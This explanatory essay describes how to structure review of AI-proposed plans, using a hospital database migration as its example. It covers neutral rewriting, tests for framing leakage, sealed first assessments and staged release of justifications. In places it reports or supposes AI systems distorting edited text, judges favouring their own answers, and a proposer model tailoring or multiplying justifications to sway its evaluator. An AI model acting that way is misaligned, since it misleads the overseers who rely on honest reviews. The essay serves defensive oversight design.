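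The proposer can instead fill in a fixed form with separate fields for each action, its timing and resources, the conditions for starting and stopping, and what happens if it fails. If the plan doesn't say how to reverse a failed action, an empty field makes that omission visible, whereas prose could hide it. But a proposer can still put framing such as "eliminate hazard" in the action field. A form designed for ordinary migrations may also lack a place for an unusual condition, such as postponing the move if the emergency department is full. Adding a field for other conditions solves that problem but gives the proposer more room to argue.

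Length limits can also give away which plan is recommended. In RewardBench, a public test for models that score answers, preferred answers were made no longer than rejected ones so that length would not reveal which was preferred. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that this reversed the clue, so that choosing the shorter answer was right in 59.7 percent of pairs. A form should therefore set the same length limits for every plan, and recommended plans should be no shorter or longer than the rest on average.

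A third party, either a person or another model, can replace loaded words in the plan while keeping its actions. The rewriter should see only the plan, so this should not be the case manager, who has read the justification to extract facts from it.

The main danger is that the rewriter changes the plan. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct grammar, deleted "perhaps" and reversed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An edit of that size to the hospital plan could turn "start the move if Friday's backup is complete" into "start the move after Friday's backup".

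A rewriter can also miss framing or add its own. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested older models on biased Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that human editors had removed, but it made many other changes and tended to add more than it took out. The best combination of model and prompt distinguished biased from neutral passages with only 64 percent accuracy. Condensing a plan can also change its framing. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) found that news summaries by language models often contained more framing than summaries by people. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of their source in about 15 percent of summaries.

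Strict rules can limit the damage. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) gives rules for rewriting scientific papers without changing their claims. The writer must keep every number, factual statement, hedge and intensifier, and must never turn an aim into an achievement. These rules need changing for plans, because intensifiers such as "urgent" and "unquestionably" are part of the framing to be removed. A rewriter of plans should keep every number, action and condition, including words such as "if" and "unless", and remove words that only praise or condemn.

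Someone then has to compare the rewrite with the original, and a language model may not be a reliable checker. Chen and colleagues asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. The models kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of edits that preserved the meaning, but changed them after only 31.9 percent of edits that should have changed them. They were especially likely to miss edits that made a claim firmer, such as deleting a condition or a hedge. A case manager can guard against this by listing the conditions in the original plan and checking that each one is still in the rewrite.

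For the hospital, the best arrangement is probably to have the proposer fill in the form, a program delete the metadata, and a third party rewrite only the free-text fields. This limits how much of the plan the rewriter can distort.

### Guessing the withheld recommendation

A case manager can measure how much framing survives these remedies by having a separate reader guess the proposer's recommendation from the stage-one text. When a submission has only one plan, the proposer always recommends it, so the test needs submissions that describe two. The hospital's proposer might describe the Saturday move and a slower one that keeps a read-only copy of the database, then recommend the Saturday move. The case manager removes the recommendation and justification, shuffles the plans, and asks the reader which one the proposer preferred. If the text contains no clues, the reader will be right half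 the time.

In an invented example, a reader guesses correctly on 84 of 100 raw submissions. A fresh session of the same model reads the rewritten versions and guesses correctly on 68. If a is the accuracy and n the number of submissions, an approximate 95 percent interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

The reader's advantage over chance is 2a − 1, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a reader who is always right.

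| Text | Correct guesses | 95 percent interval for accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 84 of 100 | 77 to 91 percent | 0.68 |
| Rewritten | 68 of 100 | 59 to 77 percent | 0.36 |
| Chance | 50 of 100 | | 0 |

Rewriting nearly halved the advantage, but the interval for the rewritten text lies above 50 percent, so the text still leaks. A reader who knew the answer in 36 percent of cases and tossed a coin in the rest would have an advantage of 0.36.

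A poor guesser can make a leaky text look safe, so the reader should be a strong model that has been told what kinds of clues to look for and shown some solved examples. A crude program is a useful second reader, because if a word count can pick out the recommended plan, the case manager knows what to fix. On five public sets of labels for testing judges, Chen and colleagues reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels with predictors that used only surface form.

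### What clinical trials learned about guessing

Medical researchers use a similar measure. In a blinded drug trial, patients do not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and researchers may ask them to guess. The blinding index that Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004 is the number of right guesses in a group minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of people in the group, including those who answer "don't know". If everyone guesses, this equals 2a − 1, where a is the fraction who guess correctly. An older index, published by James and colleagues in 1996, combines the groups and runs from 0, when everybody guesses correctly, to 1, when everybody answers "don't know".

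Bang's index scores each group separately. If every patient guesses "drug", the index is 1 in the drug group and −1 in the placebo group, which suggests optimism rather than failed blinding. The guessing test for plans should likewise give separate results for submissions that recommend the faster plan and those that recommend the slower one. Otherwise, if proposers usually prefer speed, a reader who always guesses the faster plan will seem to detect leakage.

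Correct guesses in a trial can also have a cause other than a leak. Patients who recover may infer from their recovery that they took the drug. The 2010 revision of CONSORT, the main guidelines for reporting trials, dropped the request to report how well blinding had succeeded, partly because of doubts about whether tests of blinding are valid. Similarly, a reader may identify the recommended plan because it is the better one.

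A coin toss can separate the two explanations. The proposer fixes the steps of both plans, tosses a coin to decide which plan it must recommend, and then writes the submission. The steps cannot depend on the coin, so a reader who beats chance must be using the write-up. If the reader gets 55 of 100 right on the rewritten text, with an interval from 45 to 65 percent, there is no clear evidence of a leak in the wording. Much of the 68 percent in the ordinary test would then probably come from the steps.

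### Judging the same plan under two framings

A reader may guess the recommendation from a clue that has no effect on the evaluator, while a confident tone may sway the evaluator without revealing anything specific. The paired-framing test measures the effect on verdicts directly:

1. Write a favorable and an unfavorable version of each neutral plan, with identical actions, times and conditions.
2. Have someone who will not judge the plans confirm that both versions contain the same facts.
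3. Give each version to the evaluator in a separate session, and count how often the verdict changes.
4. Give the evaluator one of the versions again in a new session, and count how often the verdict changes although the text does not.
5. Subtract the share of changes in step 4 from the share in step 3.

Suppose that verdicts on 100 plans change 18 times between framings and 7 times on repetition. Lukassen and colleagues call the difference, 11 percentage points, the excess. Its interval runs from roughly 2 to 20 points. They call the evaluator biased only if the whole interval lies above 5 points, a margin they chose by judgment. By that standard, this result is unclear. With the same rates on 400 plans, the interval would run from about 6 to 16 points, and the evaluator would count as biased.

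Human evaluators would remember the plan, so the case manager has to randomly assign the versions to different people and compare how often each group approves.

Comparing approval rates can hide changed verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 10 of the 18 changes benefit the favorable version and 8 benefit the unfavorable one, the approval rates differ by only 2 points. The two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues report net differences of this kind, so the labels may have changed more individual verdicts than the figures suggest. Popov found such cancellation in Gemini's scores, where replacing the name "Sergey" with "Chen" raised one document's score by 0.24 points and lowered another's by 0.35. Reviewers should therefore report results for individual plans alongside the average.

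An evaluator that approves everything will pass the paired-framing test. The case manager can catch this by adding versions of the plan with a real change, such as cutting the time for copying the database from five hours to one. An evaluator that also ignores the missing four hours is not reading the plan carefully enough to be useful.

### Why leakage cannot reach zero

A plan's steps imply some of the reasons for it. If the proposer allots five hours to the move, it presumably expects the move to take less time than that. If it compares the number of appointments before and after copying, it is guarding against lost records. The case manager could hide these reasons only by hiding the steps, which would leave the evaluator with no plan to judge.

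The guessing test has a corresponding limit. Let x stand for the steps of two plans, A and B, and r for the one that the proposer recommends. The best possible reader picks the more probable answer each time, so its average accuracy is

E[max(P(r = A | x), P(r = B | x))]

This equals one half only if the steps never make one recommendation more likely than the other, which won't be true when the proposer bases its recommendations on what the plans contain.

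A judge's bias can survive a change of wording. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied models that, as judges, preferred their own wrong answers to another model's correct ones. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms weakened the preference. But when they had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers had the same style, the preference grew stronger again. The judges then seemed to choose the answer they agreed with.

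Even a form that supplied all the wording would leave clues about which model had filled it in. Chae and colleagues had ten models build sets of story ingredients by choosing 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

A realistic target is the accuracy a reader achieves from a bare list of the plan's actions, times, resources and conditions. Once readers are no more accurate with the rewritten text than with that list, further editing would remove information the evaluator needs.

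## Recording and sealing the first assessment

After reading the neutral stage-one text, the evaluator writes the first assessment. If it contained only the word "reject" and the evaluator switched to "approve" after reading the justification, nobody could tell which objection, if any, the justification had resolved.

### What the record contains

The table shows a fuller record for the hospital plan, with invented figures.

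| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict, from 0 (reject) to 5 (approve as written); 3 or more counts as approval | 2 |
| Probability of success: booking open by 7 a.m. on Monday and no appointments lost | 60 percent |
| Probability of serious harm: clinics have no appointment lists on Monday | 15 percent |
| Score for time, from 0 to 2 | 1: "Time allotted: five hours." |
| Score for recovery from failure, from 0 to 2 | 0: "no way back to the old servers" |
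| Checks run | Divided the size of the database (1.2 terabytes) by the network speed (110 megabytes per second). Copying alone takes about three hours. |
| Open questions | Has anyone rehearsed the move? Who can repair a failed copy on Sunday, when the vendor's support line is closed? |
| Facts that would change the verdict | A complete rehearsal within five hours would raise the chance of success to about 75 percent. A read-only copy of the old database on another machine would raise the verdict to 4. |

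The hospital should define the scale and its terms in advance, so that the evaluator cannot decide afterwards that a 2 meant "acceptable with reservations". *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. The record needs two probabilities because a migration can fail harmlessly, for instance when the copy breaks off on Saturday night while the old servers are still running.

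Each score comes with the passage that supports it. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a grading system in which a language model must cite supporting passages and a program checks the citations. When they removed this requirement, the model's agreement with human graders fell on all four of their datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These drops are about as large as the uncertainty in the measurements, so the better reason to cite passages is that somebody else can check them. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) comes with a script that compares each quoted fragment with the exact file it came from, and a review team could do the same with the stage-one text. An omission has no passage to quote, so the evaluator should cite the empty field in the proposer's form.

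The last row serves the same purpose as a DNA analyst's list of what would count as a match. If the justification contains the rehearsal log, a rise to 75 percent matches the evaluator's prediction. If the evaluator approves the plan after reading about double bookings, which are not in the record, the change needs more explanation.

### Committing before and after reading the plan

Before opening the plan, the evaluator can also record their criteria, the risks they expect, or a plan of their own, based on the task, the constraints and the facts about the hospital's systems. This helps keep the plan from influencing the standards they judge it by. An evaluator who reads the plan first may come to think that speed matters most because the plan is fast, and may not notice that it lacks a fallback. If they have already written "What happens if the copy fails?", they will look for the answer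 in the plan.

Committing to a verdict after reading the plan but before reading its justification protects the assessment from the justification's influence. Committing only to criteria would not, because an evaluator could keep "recovery from failure" on the list but score it more generously after reading about double bookings in the justification. But the verdict comes too late to stop the plan from influencing the choice of criteria, so it is worth committing to the criteria before reading the plan as well.

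Hong and colleagues fix the criteria once for a whole task. A language model turns the human grading guide into a checklist, with descriptions of each score and rules for evidence. Since the model may write a different checklist each time, they freeze one version and use it for every text. Without this step, agreement with human graders fell by 0.02 to 0.07, though this estimate is again very uncertain. A single checklist for all the hospital's database migrations also prevents anyone from tailoring it to a plan they have already seen.

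Writing a whole plan in advance is riskier, because the evaluator may mark down anything different, as Kumar and colleagues suspected theirs did. A model whose own answer is wrong may also reject a correct one, as the title *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* suggests. People, too, may grow attached to what they have committed to. According to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), researchers who register a method in advance may unconsciously avoid good criticism of it. For most plans, criteria and a short list of risks are probably enough, and the evaluator should be free to add risks that become apparent only from the plan.

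### How to seal the record

Sealing relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash of a record without publishing the record, and cannot later swap in another version unnoticed.

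A short record is easy to guess, however. If it held only the verdict and the two probabilities in whole percentages, there would be 6 × 101 × 101 = 61,206 possible records. A computer could hash them all in about a second and see which one matched. The evaluator prevents this by adding a long random value r, often called a salt, before hashing:

C = H(record ‖ r)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means that the two pieces are joined end to end, and C is the published hash. The full procedure is as follows:

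1. The evaluator saves the record as a file, together with the hash of the stage-one text. If the evaluator is a language model, the file also lists the model version, the prompt and the number of the run.
2. The evaluator's software draws r and computes C.
3. The software sends C to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that returns a signed receipt with the hash and the time.
4. The case manager stores the file, r and the receipt where neither the evaluator nor the proposer can delete them.
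5. The case manager confirms that the file and r produce C, and only then releases the justification.
6. Anyone who later doubts the record can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the receipt.

If several evaluators judge the same plan, they should all publish their hashes before any of them opens a record. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) uses this rule to stop evaluators from copying one another's scores.

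*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the internet standard for such receipts. The authority receives only the hash, so the hospital need not reveal any details of its systems. An outside clock is necessary because anyone can backdate a file by changing the date on their own computer (Yamada, 2018, *How to Crack Pre-registration*). Some AI researchers acknowledge this weakness in their own records. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) gives hashes and file times for its 16 registration documents, but offers them as a record rather than proof because no third party attested the times. *The Recall Trap* (2026) doesn't describe a test as preregistered if the only earlier document was a dated working note.

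Two receipts can also be too close together to show which came first. Under the standard, the gap between them has to exceed the sum of their margins of error, unless the authority guarantees their order. Without that guarantee, receipts accurate to within one second must be more than two seconds apart. A hospital committee that deliberates for two days can ignore this, but a language model may finish stage one and open the justification within seconds. The case manager can solve the problem by copying the first receipt into the record of the release, because a record that contains the receipt must have been made after it.

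### What a seal does not prove

A matching hash and a valid receipt show that the record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the evaluator wrote it before reading the justification. Yamada describes researchers who finish an experiment, then register it as if it were still to come. An evaluator could similarly read the justification, then write and seal a "first" assessment, and every later check would succeed.

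The evaluator must therefore be unable to open the justification before committing to an assessment. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the researchers stored their predictions in a version-control system but noted that its timestamp "is a record, not a gate". They had also designed a program to block publication if no prediction predated the final experiment, but apparently never connected it. The hospital's case manager should test that the justification is blocked by trying to open it early from the evaluator's account.

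When the reviewer is a language model, the case manager can also store the entire prompt. If the model has no tools and no memory of earlier sessions, its only information comes from its prompt and its training, so an auditor can check whether the prompt included the justification. If the model can search files, the case manager also needs to log its searches. Logs can't show whether a human reviewer heard about the justification from a colleague.

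A seal is also not evidence that the reviewer was careful, since a careless assessment can be hashed too. The entries for checks and passages are more useful for judging care, because another person can redo the division or look up the quotation.

### Why the justification needs a seal too

The hospital record would also help a proposer change the evaluator's mind. It states the value of a complete rehearsal, 15 percentage points, and the change that would turn the verdict into an approval. A proposer that saw the record could drop the argument about double bookings and write about the rehearsal instead, or even repeat the rehearsal until one attempt finished within five hours. The evaluator would then be comparing its first assessment with reasons written to fit that assessment.

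To prevent this, the proposer has to submit the plan, the justification and all supporting files together. The case manager hashes the justification and the files, each with its own random value, and gets a receipt before extracting any facts or showing anyone the plan. The evaluator's record includes these hashes, so at the reveal the evaluator can check that the justification is the one the proposer originally submitted.

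The proposer should be allowed only one sealed justification per plan. Otherwise it could submit ten and open the one that best answers the evaluator's objections. Yamada calls the equivalent trick in research "overissuing", where someone registers many similar experiments and reports only the successes. If the proposer answers the evaluator's open questions after the reveal, the case manager should date the answers and keep them separate from the original justification.

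Even so, a proposer may guess the objections. A model that has written many plans for the same hospital may have learned that the evaluators always ask about fallbacks, and it can prepare an answer without seeing any record.

### Two designs from 2026

In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) designed a procedure for sealing the scores that language models give to other models' answers. The judge's software withholds the name of the model that wrote the answer. The judge chooses a score, combines it with a secret random value and posts a hash of the two to a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that no single party can rewrite it. The other model then reveals its identity, the judge submits the score and the random value, and a program on the ledger checks that they match the hash. Pardasani and Singh demonstrated the procedure on Anvil, which simulates such a ledger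 for testing.

In plan review, the justification would be withheld in place of the proposer's identity. The judge would also have to commit the whole record of the first assessment, since a score alone does not preserve the reasons. The proposer would have to commit its justification before seeing the score, because a model could rewrite its justification, unlike its identity, to suit the score.

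Pardasani and Singh also ran a pilot with 58 questions to test whether knowing who wrote an answer changed judges' scores. Of the 36 judge-author pairings in their two main sets of results, three showed differences significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about two. The pilot is weak evidence of bias, but the procedure doesn't depend on it. They also acknowledge that a judge might recognize an author by style, which a hash cannot prevent.

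In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Bicakci proposes a more extensive system for public agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring criteria, prompt template and software. Because the hashes don't reveal the criteria, applicants cannot tailor their applications to them, yet the agency cannot change them without detection. The model runs in a protected part of the processor, which issues a signed report of what it has loaded.

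Each evaluation produces a signed bundle with hashes of the original application, the cleaned-up text, the full model input and the output, along with an outside timestamp. The agency adds the bundle to a log that makes any later deletion or change detectable. An auditor can then check that the approved model and criteria were used, that the model's output is unchanged, and that the application on file is the one the agency evaluated. A human panel makes the funding decision and records it separately.

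Bicakci has published an architecture but no trial of it, and states that a poor model or flawed criteria would still produce poor evaluations, even though they would be verifiable. The agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved hashes, so Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian. A hospital could adopt much of the design without special hardware by hashing the original plan, the stage-one text, the prompt and the first assessment, but it would then have to trust whoever runs the computer.

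### Repeated runs

Neither design prevents someone from running the evaluator several times and sealing only the result they like. The hash and the receipt would still be valid, and there would be no record of the other runs.

Language models' verdicts vary enough between runs that someone who wants an approval can sometimes get one by repeating the review. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times over, with identical inputs and the randomness setting at zero. All ten runs agreed on 80 percent of the prompts. On the others, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of questions. Individual runs matched the model's majority verdict between 92 and 99.5 percent of the time, and newer models were not consistently steadier than older ones. But someone who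 wants an approval has the most to gain from another run when the case is close.

Suppose the evaluator approves the hospital plan in a share p of independent runs. The chance of at least one approval in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 20 percent, five runs will produce at least one approval 67 percent of the time.

AI companies have made similar selections on public leaderboards. Yang and Chen (2026) recount in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model before one release and published the best. In a simulation from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Yang and Chen show that the advantage depends on how much the variants differ. In their scenarios, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. For plan review,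 this suggests that changing the prompt or the model between runs gives more room for selection than repeating the same run.

The remedy is to decide the number of runs in advance and keep them all. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to AI systems that do research. Every attempt stays in the log once it has started, including timeouts, invalid outputs and technical failures. Otherwise, someone could use a crash as an excuse to discard an unwelcome verdict. If the procedure picks the best of several candidates, the entire search counts as one attempt.

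The hospital could commit to a fixed number of runs and a majority vote. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict from 50 runs with 95 percent probability. The case manager should log the start of each run before the output appears and seal every result.

Someone outside the team must also be able to count the runs. The time-stamping authority can't do this from its receipts, because the standard forbids it to include the requester's identity. The model provider's usage records are a better source, since they include runs that the team never sealed.

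## Revealing the justification and revising the assessment

Once the evaluator has sealed the first assessment, the case manager can release the justification. If the evaluator reads about the power cut, the double bookings and the 98 percent all at once, nobody can tell afterwards which of them changed the verdict. The case manager therefore releases the justification in parts:

1. Checkable facts, each with the result of the check.
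2. Arguments and forecasts.
3. Statements of confidence.
4. Earlier reviews, and the proposer's identity if the evaluator needs it at all.

After each release, the evaluator goes through the assessment entry by entry, marks each one as kept or changed, and seals the result before seeing more. The log should also include the time of each release. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene work, similarly advises investigators to record the information they receive before and during an examination.

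One sentence may need to be split across three releases. Suppose the proposer writes, "We have rehearsed the move, and a move that works in rehearsal will work on the night, so we are 98 percent certain." The rehearsal is a fact, the step from rehearsal to success is an argument, and the 98 percent figure is a statement of confidence.

The order follows the forensic rule of starting with the least biasing and most objective material. It also lets the evaluator draw conclusions from the facts before reading the proposer's. Dror recommends this for crime scene investigators, who should form a hypothesis from the scene before they hear the one the police favor. The confidence figure comes late so that the evaluator first judges the evidence behind it. Telling the evaluator to disregard the figure could backfire, since Dror warns that deliberate efforts to resist a bias can strengthen it.

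### What fingerprint examiners changed

The original forensic procedure let examiners change anything after the reveal if they documented it. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*, recorded how examiners used that freedom. They gave each of 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints, 17 with both prints from the same finger and 5 with prints from different fingers, without telling them the proportions. The software first showed only the unidentified print. Examiners marked its features, mostly points where ridges end or split, and colored each area by how clear it was. Then the software showed the comparison print, and examiners could add, move or delete marks on the first print.

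Every examiner made changes. Across 2,957 comparisons, they left 87 percent of their original points in place, moved 6 percent and deleted 7 percent. They added points equal to 17 percent of the original number. They had added or deleted points in 90.3 percent of the comparisons in which they declared a match.

Many of these changes were probably legitimate. In inconclusive comparisons, examiners had added or deleted points 56 percent of the time when the prints came from the same finger, but only 23 percent of the time when they came from different fingers. A print from the same finger presumably drew their attention to real features they had missed. A panel that reviewed a sample of the changes found most of them reasonable, but also found a few features that nobody could have detected without the comparison print.

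Only one of the 578 comparisons between different fingers ended in a false match. The examiner who made it had marked 17 points, then deleted 16, moved the last one and added 13 others, and rated the comparison as easy. None of the ten other examiners who received the same pair declared a match.

Unrestricted revision therefore led to few false matches in this study, although no group worked under stricter rules for comparison. But the changes were a poor sign of error. Flagging every match with added or deleted points would have caught the one false match along with about 1,530 correct ones. Flagging only extensive changes would reduce the false alarms, but some examiners who made such changes were right. Ulery and colleagues cite another study in which examiners made false matches without extensive changes.

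The examiner's habits were a clearer sign. The examiner kept none of the original points in 16 of 22 comparisons and deleted 7.5 points per comparison, against a median of 0.7 for all examiners. A hospital should likewise track each evaluator's revisions over many plans. It can't assume those revisions will be as harmless as the examiners' changes, because a justification, unlike a fingerprint, may be written to persuade its reader.

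Having to document a judgment may encourage evaluators to change it. Examiners had judged some prints good enough to rule a person out but not to identify anyone. When the comparison print came from the same finger, they later declared a match for 26 percent of these prints. The figure was 1.8 percent in an earlier study by the same group that did not require examiners to mark matching features. On the 83 pairs used in both studies, the figures were 24 percent with marking and 3 percent without. Ulery and colleagues suspect that marking the features in detail affected the examiners' judgment. These matches were correct, but an evaluator who has to answer every argument for a plan in writing might similarly persuade themselves to accept a bad one. The revision form should therefore treat "keep" as the default and ask for reasons only when an entry changes.

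### Adapting the limits from 2015

One of the limits that Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, a cap on changes, does not suit plan review well. Even a cap set as a proportion of the whole analysis works better for a fingerprint with dozens of points than for the hospital's record, which has five scores and probabilities. A single verified fact might justify changing three of them, while one unjustified change to the verdict is enough to get a bad plan approved.

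Letting evaluators add to the first analysis but not delete from it works well for objections. The hospital's evaluator, for example, could not erase "no way back to the old servers" but could write an answer underneath.

Tying changes to the evaluator's initial confidence is also useful. Before sealing the record, the evaluator marks each entry as certain, probable or doubtful in an extra column. The 60 percent chance of success would be doubtful, because the evaluator does not know whether anyone has rehearsed the move. The zero for recovery would be certain, because it rests on a quotation from the plan. The evaluator can change doubtful or probable entries alone, but refers any change to an entry marked certain to a second evaluator. If many entries are doubtful, Dror and colleagues advise bringing in more examiners before anyone sees the reference material.

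The fingerprint study is evidence against their strictest option, a ban on changing confident judgments. In 72 percent of their matches, examiners changed points in areas they had colored as clear, where they should have been sure of every point. Nearly all of those matches were correct, so a ban would have blocked many harmless changes.

### Good and bad reasons for a change

These limits don't separate good reasons from bad ones, so the hospital also needs rules about reasons. It should accept three kinds.

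Suppose the evaluator misread the network speed as 110 megabits per second when the text gives it in megabytes. Copying would then seem to take a day instead of three hours. The justification may alert the evaluator to the mistake, but the correction has to be based on the stage-one text, and someone who has not read the justification should be able to confirm it. The examiner in the Mayfield case also revised his first reading, but he based the new one on the suspect's print.

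If the justification contains a new fact, someone has to confirm it with a source other than the proposer. The evaluator then changes only the entries in the assessment that the fact affects.

**An argument the evaluator has checked.** The evaluator writes out the argument's steps and looks for a case where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. The argument about double bookings fails because a read-only copy cannot accept bookings. But suppose the proposer argues that a faster network would not speed up the move because the old disks can't deliver data any faster. If the specifications confirm the disks' limit, the evaluator can mark a request for a faster network as answered.

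The proposer's confidence is not a good reason to revise the assessment, because the evaluator cannot check a claim like "98 percent." If the proposer had made the same estimate for 100 earlier moves and 98 had succeeded, that record would count, but as a verified fact it would belong in the first release. An earlier reviewer's approval is not a good reason either, because it also gives the evaluator nothing to check, although the reviewer's reasons may count once the evaluator has checked them.

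Repetition can make a message more persuasive. In an experiment from *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, 318 participants received politically biased messages three times. The study's measure of the shift in their voting preferences rose from 72.1 percent after the first exposure to 91.2 percent after the second and 98.6 percent after the third. The messages had a similar slant but may have differed in content, so some of the increase may have come from new material. Still, if the hospital's justification mentions double bookings in four places, the case manager should release that argument only once.

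A proposer could also keep sending new arguments after the reveal until the evaluator gives in. Dror describes a similar problem in criminal cases, where prosecutors press experts to reconsider their conclusions. The hospital can allow one round of answers to the evaluator's open questions and then end the exchange.

### A persuasive argument that nobody can check

Suppose the justification also includes the argument that a plan without a fallback is safer, because having one would make the technicians less careful on Saturday night. This is plausible, but nobody can check before Saturday whether it is true of this team.

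A compelling argument for a plan may deserve little weight under Bayes' rule. If a skilled proposer could write one for 90 percent of the plans that would succeed and 80 percent of those that would fail, reading it should multiply the odds of success by 90/80, or 1.125. That would raise the chance of success from 60 to 63 percent. An evaluator who finds the argument compelling may raise their estimate much further.

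An evaluator who can't check an argument is also more likely to judge it by its surface features. Curley and colleagues describe the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people who know little about a subject tend to process information superficially or rely on attitudes they already hold.

The evaluator should therefore leave the entry unchanged and log the argument as unresolved. The case manager can then look for a version that someone can check, such as by asking how the same technicians behaved in earlier moves with a fallback. This rule will sometimes exclude a true and important argument, especially when a plan involves something nobody has tried. The person who chooses the plan can still accept such an argument, but then takes responsibility for it openly, whereas a higher score would have hidden its influence.

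### How strict to be

Strict rules can preserve a mistake from the first assessment, especially if the evaluator resists evidence against a favored verdict, as the jurors in Carlson and Russo's experiments did. Language models may also tend to defend or abandon their earlier answers, but showing this would require separate evidence. A mistaken rejection could harm the hospital, since the old servers lose power on Sunday whether or not it has an approved plan for moving the database.

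If the rules for revising an assessment are loose, the justification can still decide the verdict. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) report in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that participants in the risk-assessment experiment mentioned earlier used a scoring tool to estimate a fictitious offender's risk of committing another crime, and then learned the correct score. Irrelevant information still influenced their final judgments, even when they had a correct first result. The experiment did not test whether requiring participants to document changes would have helped.

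Some changes in an assessment are just noise. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts examined the same prints twice and reached different conclusions 10 percent of the time. An evaluator whose opinion drifts this way can easily find something in the justification to explain the change.

The hospital should probably require a good reason for each change but be fairly loose about the number of changes. An evaluator who finds three good reasons can then correct three entries, but merely feeling reassured isn't grounds for correcting any. The hospital has to measure how often revisions help and how often they do harm to know whether this balance is right.

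### Stronger grounds to approve than to reject

Let p be the chance that the plan succeeds, L the loss from approving a plan that fails, and D the loss from rejecting one that would have succeeded. Approving has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × L is less than p × D, which means

p > L / (L + D)

If a wrong approval is nine times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the plan needs more than a 90 percent chance of success to justify approval. If it is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80 percent. The power cut lowers the threshold because it makes a wrong rejection more harmful.

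The hospital should set the two losses before the reveal and change them only in response to a verified fact. Otherwise the evaluator's threshold may shift with their inclination. Curley and colleagues report a study in which jurors who were more prone to convict also required less proof to be sure "beyond reasonable doubt".

Fingerprint examiners may demand more evidence for a match than for an exclusion. In the letters that followed *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane and colleagues discuss an experiment in which experts re-examined prints they had judged before, while researchers tried to sway some of their decisions. The experts abandoned 5 of 24 earlier matches but only 1 of 24 earlier exclusions, though these numbers are small.

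A justification nearly always argues for approval, so mistakes in revising the assessment will mostly favor the plan. This is a better reason to require stronger grounds for upward revisions than a high bar for approval, which does not justify the requirement by itself. Krane and colleagues make a similar point about forensic evidence. In four laboratories, on average more than 90 percent of the evidence connected a suspect to the crime scene or the victim, which could lead examiners to expect a match.

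The evaluator should therefore move an entry toward approval only for one of the three accepted reasons, but can move it away from approval because of a specific unresolved doubt. For example, an evaluator who reads in the justification that staff have never used the new system can lower the estimated chance of success before anyone confirms this.

### When a second evaluator steps in

The hospital could call in a second evaluator when a revision turns a rejection into an approval, moves a probability by more than 20 percentage points, or changes an entry marked as certain. These limits are examples, and the hospital should adjust them if they flag too many sound revisions.

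The second evaluator starts with the stage-one text, seals an independent first assessment, and then receives the same releases as the first evaluator. In ordinary fingerprint work, according to *Resolving latent conflict*, a second examiner also repeats the analysis, comparison and evaluation. But repeating the steps is a weak check if the second person knows the first result. Dror reports that in 2024 an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified a conclusion, because that examiner already knew what the first had concluded.

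The hospital's second evaluator should therefore not see the first evaluator's record or learn which change prompted the review. If the two disagree, the final report should include both verdicts, so that the person choosing the plan can see the disagreement.

An evaluator may try to avoid this extra review by giving a generous verdict in stage one, which would leave nothing to revise upward. To discourage this, the case manager can also send a random sample of unchanged approvals to a second evaluator.

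### The hospital's revision log

Suppose the hospital's facilities department had not confirmed the power cut when stage one began, so the case manager left it out of the stage-one text. The evaluator sealed the assessment shown earlier, with a verdict of 2 and a 60 percent chance of success. Confirmation has now arrived, so the first release includes the power cut.

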